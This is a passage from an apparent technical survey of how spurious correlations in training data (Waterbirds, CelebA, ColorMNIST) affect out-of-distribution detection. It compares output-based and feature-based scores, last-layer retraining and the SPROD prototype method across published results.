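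More generally, if a share c of the ID images conflict and score lowest, the detector has to accept a fraction 1 − 0.05/c of these conflicting images to accept 95% of ID images overall. At c = 5%, it can reject all the conflicting images, and the threshold stays among the ordinary ones. At c = 50%, as in the balanced test set of the original Waterbirds, it has to accept 90% of the conflicting images. FPR95 therefore depends on which ID images the experimenter uses to set the threshold, and the same classifier's FPR95 can change substantially with the share of conflicting images.

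The two effects add together. Suppose a tenth of the known birds in the Gaussian example have the other class's environment, and the classifier's weights stay the same. At an environment mean of 2, the threshold falls from 14.1 to 8.7, and FPR95 for unknown objects on water rises from 20% to 47%. At a mean of 4, FPR95 rises from 44% to 96%.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) provides indirect evidence of how low conflicting images score in real classifiers. It tested a procedure that flags training images whose classification by a trained model is fragile. On Waterbirds, the procedure flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two ordinary groups. The ordinary groups still supplied 293 of the 462 flagged images because they are so much larger. The evidence is indirect because fragility is a different measurement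 from a detection score, and because these were training images, whereas a threshold should be set using images the model has not seen.

In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) ranked the held-out images of each class by their loss under ordinary ERM classifiers. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the share of minority images increased towards the highest losses. In their theory, the logits of a class form two overlapping normal distributions, one for majority images and one for minority images. The Gaussian example gives the same pattern once it includes conflicting images.

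But an image with a high loss can have either a low or a high detection score. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, the loss is fairly high and the score is low. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, both the loss and the score are higher, because the classifier is 99% confident in the wrong label. Conflicting images of the second kind do not lower the threshold.

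Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, just as a detector does on known inputs. They measured confidence as half the log-odds, which ranks images in the same order as |L|. On all five of their datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst group under ERM had disproportionately many confident errors. On CelebA, accuracy in that group even fell as the classifier abstained more, because its most confident predictions were more often wrong. In the Gaussian example, accuracy falls in this way once the environment mean exceeds 3. At 4, a typical waterbird on land has log-odds of −14, so the classifier labels it a landbird with fairly high confidence. The assumption that conflicting images all score lowest is therefore an extreme case, and the real effect on the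 threshold should be smaller.

### Unknown objects in unfamiliar settings

Non-spurious OOD inputs offer a way to test the Gaussian example, since a cat in a living room has no familiar background to raise its score. Let both of its features follow N(0, 1). The log-odds then have a mean of 0 and the same spread σ as before, and

$$\text{FPR95} = 2\,\Phi(-\lambda/\sigma)$$

This falls from about 18% to 5% to 0.1% as the environment mean goes from 0 to 2 to 4. Known birds gain evidence from their backgrounds, which raises the threshold, so the cat is more likely to fall below it. The example suggests that a stronger correlation should make such inputs easier to reject, but Ming and colleagues found the opposite on all their datasets. Zhang and Ranganath's results for ERM were mixed.

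The lowered threshold may explain the difference. The Gaussian example has no separate group of conflicting images, so nothing keeps the threshold low as the ordinary birds' scores rise. The table below gives FPR95 for non-spurious inputs when some of the known test images have the other class's environment, again with the weights unchanged.

| Environment mean | No conflicting images | A tenth conflicting | Half conflicting |
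|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 16% | 74% |

At an environment mean of 3, the evidence from the bird and the evidence from the background cancel on average, so a waterbird on land scores no higher than a cat in a living room. The detector then accepts cats at the same rate as conflicting birds. At a mean of 4, the rate for cats comes back down because the classifier is now confident in the wrong label for many conflicting birds, which raises their scores.

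This is a hypothesis, and the calculation overstates the effect. It assumes the classifier learned nothing from the exceptions in its training data, whereas the best predictor would give the background less weight because of them. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by setting the threshold twice for the same classifier, once on all known images and once on only those with the usual background. If the hypothesis is right, most of the rise in FPR95 for non-spurious inputs should disappear with the second threshold.

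A rival explanation is that supposedly unfamiliar settings often contain familiar environment features. An indoor scene may have a blue wall, and a classifier that puts a large weight on blue would treat the wall as strong evidence of water. If the environment feature of such inputs had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, FPR95 in the original example, with no conflicting images, would be 29% at an environment mean of 2, compared with 18% at 0. Ming and colleagues' detectors accepted assorted scenes more often than house numbers, which fits this explanation. However, the lowered threshold could produce the same ordering if the scenes score higher to begin with.

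## How does detection change as the correlation in the training data grows?

Classifiers trained by ERM generally get worse at rejecting unknown inputs as the correlation between environment and label grows, but it is unclear by how much. On Waterbirds, the detector already accepts about 60% of spurious OOD inputs when there is no correlation, and stronger correlation raises that share by not much more than the variation between training runs. The clearest evidence comes from a much simpler task with coloured digits.

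### The three tasks

Ming and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind. They used ERM to train ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on datasets with different values of r, and measured detection with the energy score. They trained four times in each case. For Waterbirds and CelebA they started from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and for the digits they started from scratch. They held out a fifth of the training images to choose settings such as the learning rate. Those images have the same correlation as the rest, so choosing this way did not favour settings that make the network ignore the background.

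For Waterbirds they used r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with empty land and water scenes as the spurious OOD inputs.

In the CelebA task of grey hair and gender, r is about 0.8 for both classes. Ming and colleagues removed images to make a second version with r = 0.7. They went no lower because too few images would have remained for stable training, so this task has no version without a correlation.

ColorMNIST has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with 0 and 1 as the known classes. The usual colours are red and purple for 0, and green and pink for 1. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same four colours, and the non-spurious ones are photographs of textures and scenes. For this task, Ming and colleagues define r as the probability of each single usual colour and set it to 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45. A digit therefore appears on one of its two usual colours 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.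 The table gives these totals so that the three tasks are comparable.

| Task | Share in usual environment | Spurious FPR95 | Spurious AUROC | Non-spurious FPR95 | Non-spurious AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 88.5 | 19.2 | 92.8 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 81.0 | 37.4 | 92.5 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39 ± 12.50 | 79.8 | 51.3 | 86.8 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.18 ± 1.76 | 83.3 | 12.1 | 97.9 |
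| CelebA | 0.8 | 71.28 ± 4.12 | 82.0 | 13.9 | 97.5 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.5 | 5.40 ± 1.81 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.7 | 13.50 ± 1.90 | 94.9 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.9 | 30.45 ± 10.42 | 86.7 | 7.6 | 97.5 |

All figures except the shares are percentages. The ± values are standard deviations over the four runs, and each non-spurious figure is an average over three image collections.

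### How much of the rise could be chance?

Every FPR95 in the table rises with the correlation, and Ming and colleagues conclude that detection is "severely worsened". The support for this is rather weak for spurious inputs on Waterbirds, where FPR95 rises by 14.5 percentage points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Each average comes from four runs, so its standard error is half the standard deviation across runs, and the difference has a standard error of about 8.8 points. If the correlation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. Nearly all of the rise comes between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. From 0.7 to 0.9, FPR95 rises by only 0.17 points, although the share of exceptions in the training data falls from 30% to 10%.

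The detector accepts 59.89% of the empty scenes even at r = 0.5, where the background is uncorrelated with the label. Something other than the correlation must cause these errors. If it has the same effect at r = 0.9, it accounts for about four fifths of the false acceptances there.

FPR95 rises more for non-spurious inputs, by an average of 32 points, and this rise is less likely to be due to chance. It rises by 37.7 points for iSUN, with a standard error of 9.4, and by 30.1 points for LSUN, with a standard error of 9.1. The rise of 28.6 points for house numbers is less certain because the results at r = 0.9 varied a great deal between runs. These rises count against the simplest account of the failure, in which a familiar background raises the unknown object's score, because non-spurious inputs are supposed to lack a familiar background. On that account, the gap between spurious and non-spurious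 inputs should also widen as r grows, but in FPR95 it narrows from 41 points to 23.

The CelebA results are compatible both with no effect and with FPR95 rising at the same average rate as on Waterbirds. FPR95 for bald men rises from 70.18% to 71.28%, well within the spread between runs, but r changes by only 0.1. At the Waterbirds rate, FPR95 would rise by about 3.6 points, and the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points.

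ColorMNIST gives the strongest support for the conclusion. FPR95 for spurious inputs rises at both steps, by 25 points in total, which is nearly five times the standard error. The gap between spurious and non-spurious inputs widens from 5 points to 23, as expected if the shared colour were responsible. Detection also works well without a correlation, so most of the failure at the highest setting appears only once colour predicts the label. However, the dataset is not very realistic, since a plain coloured background is about the easiest environment feature a network could learn.

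The ColorMNIST classifiers also made almost no mistakes on known digits, labelling 99.97% correctly at the highest correlation. If a tenth of those test digits had the other class's colours, as in training, the classifiers must have got at least 99.7% of these right. They were clearly using the digits' shapes, but FPR95 was still more than five times as high as without the correlation. A likely reason is that the colour made the classifiers more or less confident without changing their answers, as moderate reliance on the background does in the Gaussian example. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee good detection. Average accuracy is an even weaker warning sign, since on Waterbirds it fell only from 96.9% at r = 0.5 to 94.7% at r = 0.9.

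### FPR95 and AUROC disagree

On Waterbirds, as the correlation grows, FPR95 worsens more for non-spurious inputs (by 32 points, against 14.5 for spurious ones), while AUROC worsens more for spurious inputs (by 8.7 points, against 6.0). The gap between the two kinds of input narrows in FPR95. In AUROC it widens from about 4 points at r = 0.5 to a peak of nearly 12 at r = 0.7, then falls to 7 at r = 0.9.

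FPR95 and AUROC disagree most clearly between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. FPR95 for non-spurious inputs nearly doubles, from 19.2% to 37.4%, while AUROC stays at about 92.5%. The ranking of known and unknown images barely changes, but the detector makes many more errors at the threshold FPR95 uses. A minority of low-scoring known birds would have this effect, because they would lower that threshold but barely change AUROC, which averages over all the known birds. In the Gaussian example with a tenth of the known birds in the other class's environment, moving the environment mean from 0 to 3 raises FPR95 for cats in living rooms from 18% to 50%, but lowers AUROC only from 97% to 95%.

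For spurious inputs, AUROC falls by 7.6 points over the same step, which suggests that the ranking itself has changed. Some images of empty lakes now score higher than bird images that used to score above them. The Waterbirds data are thus consistent with a lower threshold for non-spurious inputs, and with both a lower threshold and higher scores for spurious ones. This interpretation is based on averages over four noisy runs, and the score distributions at each r would be better evidence.

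The labels that the classifiers gave to empty scenes are a more direct check that the environment is the cause. They matched the background for 93.9% of the water scenes and 80.7% of the land scenes. The land figure is weaker evidence because about three quarters of the training images in Waterbirds show landbirds, so a classifier that ignored the background might well call most empty scenes landbirds. That can't explain the water figure, since waterbirds are the less common class, so the water figure is good evidence that these classifiers use water to choose a label.

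Ming and colleagues report one average for each kind of scene instead of a figure for each r. If a classifier trained at r = 0.5 also labelled most empty lakes as waterbirds, the correlation could not be the reason. If the share of empty lakes labelled as waterbirds rose steadily with r, that would connect the correlation to the classifier's labels, but not yet to what the detector accepts.

### What else changes with r

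Raising r in a dataset of fixed size also reduces the number of exceptions. Zohrabi and colleagues list the group sizes for two versions of Waterbirds with 4,795 training images each. In the smaller class, the number of images with the other class's background falls from about 545 at r = 0.5 to 111 at r = 0.9. The background becomes more informative and the exceptions become rarer, and either change could hurt detection. A network can memorise 111 exceptions more easily than 545, and a detector has fewer examples for determining whether such a bird is familiar.

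A small experiment by Zohrabi and colleagues separates the effect of the correlation from the effect of having few minority images. They used images from both versions and fixed the number per minority group, so that at 90% correlation each majority group was nine times as large. With very few images per minority group, detection was slightly better at 90%, possibly because the extra majority images made the estimates of each class more stable. With about four images per minority group, detection was better at 50%. This suggests that the correlation itself does some harm once there are enough minority images to learn from. But the experiment measured distances inside a pretrained network that they had not trained further on the bird images, so the result may not carry over to classifiers trained by ERM.

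Random variation between Waterbirds datasets is a further difficulty. Zhang and Ranganath generated a new dataset for each correlation strength with Sagawa and colleagues' published script, which places birds on backgrounds at random. After collecting their main results, they found that the random seed drastically affected how well ERM classifiers detected unknown inputs, because some seeds produced harder datasets.

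If each value of r has only one generated dataset, the difference in detection between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 includes random variation between the two datasets as well as the effect of the correlation. Training four times on the same dataset does not average out that variation, so if Ming and colleagues used one dataset per setting, their standard deviations understate the uncertainty. A better design would generate several datasets at each r and match them across values of r, keeping the same birds and changing only as many backgrounds as the new value requires.

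### Replications

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the experiment on three tasks, at r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, usually with five training runs per setting. For spurious OOD inputs, detection with the energy score, the maximum softmax probability and two similar output-based scores got worse as the correlation grew. They kept the training set the same size at every r, and their ID test sets were balanced, so changes in the mix of known test images cannot explain this trend. Detection with scores computed from internal features changed less with r, though it was often poor at every r.

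Their CelebA task classifies hair as blond or not blond, whereas the original task used grey hair. The environment feature is still gender. Using blond hair allowed a version without a correlation (r = 0.5), which the grey-hair task lacks. The training set has 5,548 images at every correlation strength, and at r = 0.5 each of the four groups has 1,387, according to the counts that Zohrabi and colleagues give for a dataset of the same size. The CelebA test is therefore much more informative than a step from 0.7 to 0.8.

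The digit task is more relevant to why ERM fails, because which feature better predicts the label depends on r. The colour is red or green, and the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The digit contributes log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, to the log-odds of the label, while the colour contributes 0.85 at r = 0.7 and 2.2 at r = 0.9. The predictor with the lowest expected loss should therefore follow the digit at r = 0.7 and the colour at r = 0.9.

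The classifiers behaved this way. On a balanced test set, where colour is useless, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 48.9%, which is about chance. In this task, using colour lowers the average training loss. In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so a network can minimise the loss without relying on the background. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell less there, from 93.1% at r = 0.7 to 89.4% at r = 0.9.

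For non-spurious inputs, the replication gives less support to the original finding. With the maximum softmax probability, going from r = 0.7 to r = 0.9 changed AUROC as follows:

| Task | Non-spurious inputs | AUROC at r = 0.7 | AUROC at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Blue digits | 73.6% | 85.0% |
| Waterbirds | House numbers | 97.0% | 91.5% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | House numbers | 94.5% | 94.1% |

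Detection declined clearly only on Waterbirds, whereas Ming and colleagues reported a clear decline for all their tasks. Detection improved on the coloured digits. A stronger correlation does not seem to harm detection of every kind of unknown input.

The absolute numbers also differ between papers, though not in every case. With the energy score on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, Zhang and Ranganath measured an AUROC of 82.1%, close to the 81.0% that Ming and colleagues reported. In other cases, Zhang and Ranganath found values close to 50%, or below 50%, where reversing the detector's decisions would improve its performance. Ming and colleagues found no values this low with the energy score.

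A balanced test set, where half of the known images conflict with the correlation, helps explain AUROC values near 50%. In the Gaussian example with that mixture, AUROC for unknown objects in familiar settings falls from 97% to 77%, 53% and 50% as the environment mean goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 4. Birds in their usual setting still score higher than most of the unknown objects, but birds in the opposite setting score lower, and the two effects eventually cancel. AUROC never falls below 50% in this example, so the lowest values must have another cause. For instance, the network may give an empty lake a higher score than a lake partly hidden behind a bird because more of the water is visible.

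Zohrabi and colleagues compared correlations of r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 on Waterbirds with two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They tested each network both as pretrained and after further training on the bird images. Detection generally declined at the higher correlation, and output-based scores declined more than feature-based ones. Further training also generally made detection worse. ResNet-18 did not do much worse than the larger ResNet-50, so the decline is not specific to ResNet-18.

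They also report very poor results at high correlation, using the pretrained ResNet-50 without further training. The AUROC of the energy score was 62.0% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA with blond hair. It was 38.4% on UrbanCars, where both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the type of car. With ResNet-18, the AUROC on Waterbirds was 69.4%, compared with the 79.8% that Ming and colleagues measured at the same r. The comparison is loose because Ming and colleagues trained the network itself on Waterbirds. But these gaps of 10 to 18 points between set-ups at the same r are larger than the 8.7 points that Ming and colleagues found between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, so comparing results across papers is a poor guide to the effect of r.

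Other work has reused each task at only one correlation strength. Regmi, for example, used Waterbirds at about 0.9 and grey hair at about 0.8. These results show how badly detectors can do under a strong correlation, but without a comparison at r = 0.5, we can't tell how much of the failure the correlation caused.

Several groups have now found that output-based detection of spurious inputs gets worse as r rises, so the direction of the effect is fairly well established, though its size is not. But comparing values of r under ERM shows only how ERM classifiers respond to the data. Detection might decline just as much under another training objective on the same images, in which case the data would be the cause and changing the objective would not help.

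## Do the model's internal features still reveal unknown inputs?

A network that labels a picture by its water may still encode in its features that the picture contains no bird. If so, a detector could ignore the network's output and use the feature vector h(x), which the network computes just before its logits. This works very well for unknown objects in unfamiliar settings but is much less reliable for unknown objects in familiar ones. How well it works also depends partly on where the network's features came from.

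### Missing features or too little weight?

In theory, a classifier could rely on the background either because ERM never learned to recognise the birds or because it learned to but gave the background too much weight. The first happened in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network under an extreme correlation, and something closer to the second seemed to happen in simulations with more exceptions to the correlation.

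Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the second on Waterbirds. They used ERM to train a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on several versions of the dataset, then tested each classifier on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
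|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| r = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| r = 1 (no exceptions) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The classifier trained at r = 1 had no waterbirds on land in its training data, and it misclassified most of its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the classifier trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are roughly the sum of those for the bird alone and those for the background alone. The log-odds in the Gaussian example add up in the same way, so that example is less artificial than it looks.

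Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, takes three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, ignoring groups.
2. Discard the last layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which every group is equally large.

They used held-out validation images for the third step because reusing the training images worked less well. This makes sense if the network has memorised the exceptions in its training set, since the features of those exceptions would then look more orderly than the features of new images. They fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and then averaged the weights.

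On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA's blond-hair task, where blond men make up 1% of the data, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training, fell by about four points on both datasets. The method needs group labels for the validation images, but many competing methods already use these labels to choose their settings.

Waterbirds is a fairly easy test because the network had already been trained on many images of animals. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on pairs of stacked images, similar to the images Shah and colleagues used. The top image is a simple digit, which serves as the environment feature, and a harder image below it determines the label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover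 the harder feature if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training examples, a new last layer recovered the harder feature well in all three cases. The networks of Shah and colleagues, which seemed not to use the harder feature at all, may therefore still have represented some of it.

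### What group-robust training changes

If ERM learns the right features and weights them badly, an objective designed to protect the worst group might improve only the weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layer after different kinds of training. One of these was group DRO, the objective of Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was:

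| Training | Before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The 22-point gap disappears after refitting, and no group-robust method then beats ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six image and text datasets. On most of them, refitting did not improve the best group DRO classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers' last layers were already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting features better, and the evidence for this is fairly strong.

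The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence that ERM itself learns the features. A pretrained ResNet-50 never trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on the bird images. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly. Most of the network's bird features therefore come from pretraining, and ERM on 4,795 images leaves them mostly intact. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. On their other image datasets, training on the task improved the features of every network they tried, so ERM does contribute there.

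Later results also show that retraining the last layer has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting the layer often brought little improvement on chest X-rays, where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain. They suggest that ERM had already weighted the model's features correctly.

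Experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues on texture also suggest a limit to retraining only the last layer, which can only reweight the features that earlier layers provide. An ImageNet network decides by shape in only 21.4% of pictures where shape and texture conflict. Fitting a new last layer to images with their original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

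### From known classes to unknown ones

These experiments all measure how well a network tells known classes apart. The effect of a new last layer on detecting unknown inputs depends on the detection score.

Fitting the last layer to balanced groups could considerably improve an output-based score. In the Gaussian example, a layer fitted this way gives the background no weight. With an environment mean of 4 and a tenth of the known birds in the other class's environment, FPR95 for unknown objects on water would fall from 96% to 18%. The remaining 18% are objects whose own features resemble a bird's.

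Refitting the last layer leaves h(x) unchanged, so a feature-based score computed from h(x) would not change either. The vector still contains the background information, which affects the Mahalanobis distance because that distance includes every direction in which the features vary, including any that a linear classifier gives zero weight.

Features that separate waterbirds from landbirds may not separate either from boats. High worst-group accuracy after refitting shows that the features contain enough information to tell the known classes apart, but detecting unknown inputs may require additional information.

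### Output-based and feature-based scores compared

Ming and colleagues compared scores on the same ERM classifiers at a fairly high correlation between class and environment. The share of each class in its usual environment was 0.7 for Waterbirds, 0.8 for CelebA with grey hair and 0.9 for ColorMNIST. Besides the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, they tested a score based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features are active together. This score treats an input as unfamiliar if its Gram matrix values fall outside the range seen in training. The table gives FPR95.

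| Task | OOD inputs | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious | 74.68% | 74.22% | 69.35% | 58.25% |
| Waterbirds | Non-spurious | 47.53% | 37.35% | 0.80% | 0.65% |
| CelebA | Spurious | 83.70% | 71.28% | 78.75% | 81.21% |
| CelebA | Non-spurious | 22.60% | 13.94% | 2.33% | 3.11% |
| ColorMNIST | Spurious | 42.99% | 30.45% | 14.97% | 4.33% |
| ColorMNIST | Non-spurious | 3.15% | 7.65% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

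The two feature-based scores detect almost all non-spurious unknown inputs. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepts 0.80% of the house numbers and assorted scenes, while the softmax score accepts nearly half of them. The network evidently represents these pictures very differently from birds, but the output-based scores don't preserve that difference.

Suppose the network in the Gaussian example has a third feature that averages 0 for both kinds of bird, with a variance of 1, and equals 10 for house numbers. The feature doesn't help tell the birds apart, so the best classifier gives it no weight and it doesn't affect the log-odds. But it adds 100 to a house number's squared distance from each class average, while 95% of known birds lie within a squared distance of about 8. Loosening the threshold to accept known birds with unusual backgrounds would hardly affect the detection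 of house numbers, because they are still much farther away.

The same scores help far less with spurious inputs. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score accepts 69.35% of the empty land and water scenes, about five percentage points fewer than the output-based scores. This gain is small compared with the 13-point standard deviation in the energy score's FPR95 between training runs, although comparing scores on the same networks should remove some of this variation.

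No single feature-based score is reliably best for spurious inputs. Ming and colleagues write that the improvement for these inputs is most pronounced with the Mahalanobis score, but in their results the Gram score does better on Waterbirds and ColorMNIST. On CelebA, the energy score has the lowest FPR95, and the Gram score is barely better than softmax. The order on CelebA is different by AUROC, with the Mahalanobis score at 83.1%, energy at 82.0% and Gram at 68.6%.

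Ming and colleagues also plotted the CelebA features. The two hair-colour classes formed clearly separate clusters, with men and women well mixed inside each. The bald men lay between the clusters and partly overlapped them, while the house numbers lay well apart. The bald men were therefore still hard to detect even though the network's features were grouped mainly by hair colour, as intended.

### Stable but often poor

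Zhang and Ranganath's replication gave less favourable results for feature-based scores, which were fairly stable across values of r but often poor. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score could do worse than the output-based scores even when the correlation was strong.

Zhang and Ranganath suggest that a difference in method may explain part of this. They computed the distance from the last feature vector alone, whereas Ming and colleagues combined features from all the layers. Combining layers requires deciding how much each one should count, and Zhang and Ranganath note that this takes additional OOD examples for validation. The designer of a bird classifier would usually not have those examples.

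The choice of layers cannot explain the success on non-spurious inputs. Zhang and Ranganath used only the last feature vector and still measured an AUROC of 98.4% for house numbers on Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and 99.0% at r = 0.9. The layers could still matter for spurious inputs, because earlier layers respond more to local texture and colour, and their features may differ when a picture of a lake contains no feathers. The two papers also used different generated versions of Waterbirds, which vary in difficulty, so the layers may not be the whole explanation. The published numbers are not enough to settle this, but it would be easy to compute both versions of the score on the same networks.

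They attribute the stability to the features containing information about the environment whatever the correlation. To check this, they trained a separate model to predict the environment from the features of ERM classifiers.

| Task | AUROC for predicting the environment, r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 85.2% | 87.5% |

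The environment is almost as easy to decode from the features at r = 0.7 as at r = 0.9. Izmailov and colleagues also found no consistent change in how easily the background could be decoded as networks trained on Waterbirds. A stronger correlation mainly changes how the last layer uses the environment, which would explain why output-based scores decline as r increases while feature-based scores stay roughly level.

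The Gaussian example reproduces this pattern. Let the two features be the network's internal representation, and let the score be the distance to the nearest class average. With no conflicting images, 95% of known birds lie within a squared distance of 5.99. FPR95 for unknown objects on water is then:

| Environment mean | Output-based score | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 46% |
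| 2 | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 44% | 23% |

The distance score improves at first as the background becomes more informative, because an unknown object on water can then be mistaken only for a waterbird. It does not get worse after that, but it beats the output-based score only when the classifier relies heavily on the background.

The first row also illustrates why Zhang and Ranganath think that environment information in the features harms detection. At an environment mean of 0, the background is pure noise. If the network recorded only the bird, the distance score would accept 30% of the unknown objects. Recording the background as well raises this to 46%, because the threshold has to be loose enough to accept known birds with slightly unusual backgrounds, so it also accepts more unknown objects with ordinary backgrounds.

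Here the class averages and variances are known exactly, while a real detector has to estimate them. Zhang and Ranganath argue that estimating them makes detection worse when only a few of the many directions in the feature space distinguish known from unknown objects, because those directions aren't identified in advance. They therefore propose training the network to remove information about the environment from its features.

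### Splitting each class into groups

Another approach is to improve the measurement without changing the network. The average for all waterbirds lies close to the waterbirds on water, because most waterbirds in the data are on water. Waterbirds on land then look unfamiliar, which loosens the threshold. Zohrabi and colleagues designed SPROD to correct this without group labels by representing each class with several averages, which they call prototypes.

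Before anything else, SPROD rescales every training image's feature vector to length 1. It then proceeds as follows.

1. **Class prototypes.** For each class, average the feature vectors of its training images.
2. **Splitting by misclassification.** Classify every training image by its nearest prototype. Within each class, compute one average for the correctly classified images and a separate average for each class that the others were mistaken for.
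3. **Reassignment.** Move each image to the nearest of its own class's new averages, whether or not the first step classified it correctly. Then recompute the averages.

A new image's score is the negative of its distance to the nearest prototype of any class. With C classes, each class can have up to C prototypes.

The second step assumes that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird probably shares the landbirds' usual background. The Gaussian example shows when this works. With an environment mean of 4, a tenth of each class in the other's environment, and no rescaling, the waterbird prototype is at (3, 3.2) and the landbird prototype is at (−3, −3.2). The first coordinate is the invariant feature and the second is the environment feature.

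A typical waterbird on land, at (3, −4), is 7.2 from the waterbird prototype and 6.1 from the landbird prototype, so the first step misclassifies it as a landbird. An unknown object on water, at (0, 4), is only 3.1 from the waterbird prototype. It looks more familiar than the real waterbird, which is about twice as far from its nearest prototype, and a detector that accepts 95% of known birds would accept nearly every such object.

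The second step moves about four fifths of the waterbirds on land to the right group, and the third step moves nearly all the rest. The waterbirds now have prototypes near (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the landbirds have the mirror images. A typical waterbird on land is now at a distance of almost 0 from its own prototype. The unknown object is still about 3 from the nearest prototype, so the fall in FPR95 from nearly 100% to about 46% comes entirely from the tighter threshold.

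The splitting works less well when the environment is weaker. At an environment mean of 2, the first step misclassifies only about 4% of the waterbirds on land. Those few are also hard to recognise, so their average is a poor starting point for the group.

Zohrabi and colleagues used Waterbirds to test how much each step of the method contributes. With balanced data, the plain class averages from the first step were competitive on their own. At r = 0.9 all versions did worse, but the full method lost much less. They also tried ordinary clustering into the same number of groups instead of splitting by misclassification. This was slightly worse on the datasets with strong correlations and about as good on the others, so most of the benefit may come simply from having several prototypes.

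### The benchmark

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five datasets, all with spurious OOD inputs. Two are the familiar Waterbirds and CelebA blond-hair tasks, at the higher of the two correlations tested. In UrbanCars, the unknown inputs show a background and an object that usually appears with a car, but no car. Animals MetaCoCo has photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, and each test holds out two kinds as the unknown classes. Spurious ImageNet has photographs that contain a misleading cue for one of 100 classes but not the class itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

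The main results use a pretrained ResNet-50 that Zohrabi and colleagues did not train further on any of the tasks. They measured AUROC as follows, with the average FPR95 in the last column:

| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 61.9% | 88.4% |
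| Energy | 62.0% | 45.4% | 38.4% | 79.9% | 80.6% | 61.3% | 88.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 49.1% |

The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest individual training images. It ranks second on average, perhaps because it doesn't rely on class averages, which the majority group can distort. A waterbird on land looks familiar if the training set contains even a few similar birds. On Waterbirds the score does almost as well as SPROD, whose advantage comes from the other four datasets.

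Methods that use internal features can still perform poorly. The method with the lowest mean AUROC of all 12, at 58.2%, is a variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. The ordinary Mahalanobis score does far better than softmax on the three two-class datasets, but far worse on the two with many classes.

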